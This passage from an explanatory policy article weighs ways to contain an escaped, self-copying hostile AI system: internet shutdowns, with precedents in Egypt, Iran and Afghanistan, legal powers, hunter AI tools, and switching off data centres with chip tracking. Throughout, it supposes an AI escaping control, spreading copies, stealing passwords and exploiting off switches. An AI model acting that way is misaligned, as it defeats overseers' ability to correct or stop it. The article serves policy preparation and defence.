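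Withdrawing routes would do more, but the US government can't order foreign backbone companies to do it. Monitoring systems might also detect the withdrawals and reverse them automatically. He considers a complete physical disconnection infeasible because there are more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 or 20 exchanges and the main groups of cables would disrupt most traffic without stopping it.

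Even partly disrupting the internet could be useful, because copying a model takes far more bandwidth than sending it commands. A model the size of Kimi K3, at about 1.4 terabytes, would take six and a half days to send over a 20-megabit-per-second satellite link and more than six years over an old telephone modem. A one-kilobyte command would take about a seventh of a second over the same modem. A badly damaged internet might therefore keep a large model from spreading but still let existing copies coordinate.

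At best, these methods would contain the system. People would then have to find and remove the copies without using the internet. In October 2021 a faulty command took Facebook's routes off the internet, and the company's engineers lost the tools they needed to restore them. Repairs took about six hours, even though the fault was at one company and the rest of the internet was working.

### What happened when countries disconnected

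Governments have shut down the internet within their own borders many times, usually to control protests. Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, Egypt's main internet providers followed government orders and withdrew some 3,500 routes, one provider after another, in about a quarter of an hour. A small provider called Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed connected for three more days. Cables that only crossed Egypt kept carrying traffic between Europe and Asia, and some Egyptians got online by dialling foreign providers over ordinary telephone lines.

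Service returned on 2 February. The OECD estimated the direct cost at about $90 million in lost telephone and internet revenue, a rate equal to 3 or 4 percent of Egypt's output. The same share of the American economy, which produces about $30 trillion a year, would be roughly $2.5 to $3.3 billion a day. That excludes losses to the shops, factories and hospitals that depend on the connection, so the true cost would be far higher.

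Iran's internet shutdown in June 2025 is a closer parallel because officials cited cyberattacks as a reason for it. On 18 June, during the war with Israel and just after hackers had hit a large state bank, traffic between Iran and the rest of the world fell by about 97 percent. Operators filtered the traffic but left most routes in place. Many domestic services kept working on a separate national network, and most foreign access returned within about a week. During the shutdown, many Iranians could not see the evacuation warnings that Israel was posting online. No public evidence shows that the shutdown prevented further attacks. Iran disconnected its population again in January 2026, during mass protests, and that shutdown lasted for weeks.

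When the Taliban cut Afghanistan's fibre connections in September 2025, the country had no domestic network to fall back on. Mobile phones failed too, because the masts relied on the same fibre. Banks and airlines could hardly operate during the two-day shutdown.

These cases show that a government can isolate its own country within minutes if it controls a few large providers. They are much weaker evidence that a global shutdown is possible. Disconnecting a country blocks commands and new copies from abroad, but a copy already inside that can run its model locally can continue attacking systems that still work there. Iran's arrangement would protect domestic services best, but it would also leave such a copy the most targets.

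### Who could order one

An American president would rely on section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress extended to wired networks in January 1942. A president who proclaims "a state or threat of war" can close wired communications facilities, but the government must compensate their owners. A proclamation of national emergency is enough to close radio facilities, which would include mobile masts and satellite links.

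No president has used the section to shut down the internet, and lawyers disagree about how much it permits. It would apply most clearly if a foreign state had launched the attack. If a system had escaped from an American laboratory, or had no owner, the president would struggle to identify who was threatening war. A shutdown order would also have to reach thousands of separate networks, many more than in Egypt.

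British ministers have broader powers. Under the Communications Act 2003, the government can direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a provider's service to protect public safety or national security. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows emergency regulations if, for example, an event threatens serious harm by disrupting communications. These regulations last up to 30 days, but lapse sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven. Neither Act requires a war or a named attacker, but both apply only within the UK. A global shutdown would depend on dozens of governments finding similar powers and using them on the same day.

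### Sending one AI after another

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI tools. One kind, "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up processing power, leaving less for the hostile system. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would look for copies of the hostile system and delete them.

Someone tried something similar with a much simpler program in August 2003. A worm known as Welchia entered computers through the same flaw as a harmful worm called Blaster, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Whoever wrote Welchia apparently meant to help, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and, the following month, the system the State Department used to check visa applicants.

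Vermin would do this kind of damage on purpose, since every machine they filled would also become useless to its owner. A hunter would be more selective, but Vermeer sees a conflict between making it effective and keeping it under control. It may need as much independence as the adaptable system it is fighting, and people could then lose control of it too. Restrictions that kept it obedient might make it too weak. Even an off switch is a risk, because the hostile system might find and use it. The hunter's important advantage is that its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while its opponent would have to steal or rent computing power.

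He considers these tools highly speculative, but more likely to work than the other two options. They would also enter machines without permission from the owners or from the countries where the machines are located. The owners could hardly tell the tools from the hostile system, and would be right to isolate both.

Vermeer suggests combining the measures, starting with AI tools, then shutting down the internet, and using the nuclear burst only if everything else fails. The order matters because hunters travel over the same connections as the copies they target. After a shutdown, a hunter could not reach a copy it had missed, and its makers could not correct its mistakes.

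### Switching off data centres

Governments could instead switch off only the servers with specialised AI processors, on which large models run. Email and most hospital record systems would keep working, but some defenders would lose their own AI tools, as Hugging Face would have in July. A hostile system that could operate with a smaller model on ordinary workstations would survive.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California list what governments would need in place first. Their main concern is stopping the development of more dangerous models. They grade each measure by whether the technology is ready and do not consider whether governments would agree to it.

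| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Track shipments of AI chips through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspect data centres regularly, or monitor them continuously | High |
| Restrict or shut off chips at the data centre | High |
| Work out which data centres need monitoring | Medium |
| Gather AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Build chips that report their own location | Low |
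| Restrict what chips do through software or built-in hardware | Low |
| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low |

The encouraging ratings apply to stopping development, which is easier to verify than stopping a system that has spread. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place, drawing as much electricity as a town, so other states could use satellite images and power use to check whether training had stopped. A finished model needs only one server, which draws up to about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen American homes, and could be in any university basement. Inspectors who visited only large sites would miss it. Records of chip shipments would be more useful than such inspections, provided they covered small buyers and resold chips.

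Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon, because the tracking will get harder with time. They cite a forecast that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years.

Other states would also have to take part. If countries holding 95 percent of the copies switched off their AI servers for a week and one country refused, the copies there would survive and could spread again once the others reconnected, just as botnets have regrown from a small remainder. The country that refused would also have kept its AI running for a week while its rivals' was off, and each government would know this before deciding. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China have announced could help if each side could check what the other had done. Inspections and satellite images would probably be enough to verify a shutdown limited to the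 largest data centres.

### Whether it makes sense to prepare

These measures could do more harm than the system they are meant to stop. A week without the internet would certainly kill people, because ambulance dispatch would fail and medicines would go missing, while the hostile system might have done nothing worse than keep stealing passwords. Gruetzemacher accepts that cutting power could endanger life-support equipment that billions of people rely on.

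Expected harm alone is a very weak basis for deciding to shut down the internet, because the result depends so heavily on the assumed size of the catastrophe. Suppose a shutdown has a 10 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe 100 times as harmful as the shutdown. It is worthwhile on average only if the catastrophe is more than 10 percent likely without it (1 ÷ (0.1 × 100)). If the catastrophe is assumed to be a million times as harmful, the required likelihood falls to 0.001 percent, and almost any alarm would justify a shutdown. Officials should therefore ask for evidence that the system can do such harm and that a shutdown would stop it, rather than decide based on the size of the imagined disaster.

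Officials may not be sure that a system is out of control until it is too late for a shutdown to contain it. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do.

Preparing is a separate decision, and the case for it is better. Hospitals that can work offline for a week are safer in a long outage, whatever its cause. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know the country can withstand it, and gives priority to food, medicines and backup power. Vermeer finds that agreements reached before a crisis would allow coordinated local and national responses that nobody could negotiate during one. He considers prevention even more important, since none of his three options is reliable.

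CNAS recommends a public-private body modelled on the Conficker Working Group, according to Hermes. Conficker was a worm that appeared in late 2008 and looked for instructions at a list of domain names that changed every day. Companies, researchers and domain registries worked out the names in advance and registered or blocked them. This kept the worm's makers from sending new orders to most infected machines, but millions of computers stayed infected for years, so Hermes overstates the result when it calls the worm defeated. The cooperation would still be worth copying, even though an AI system would not have to rely on domain names that defenders can predict.

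Preparation can also create new dangers. A central control that let a government shut down its national network in minutes would be an obvious target for the hostile system, and any leader facing protests would be tempted to use it. When Egypt's government ordered internet providers to shut down during the 2011 protests, they had to comply partly because their licences required it. Offline procedures for hospitals and an up-to-date register of AI servers carry much less of that risk, though the register would also need good protection because a hostile system could use it to find servers to run on.
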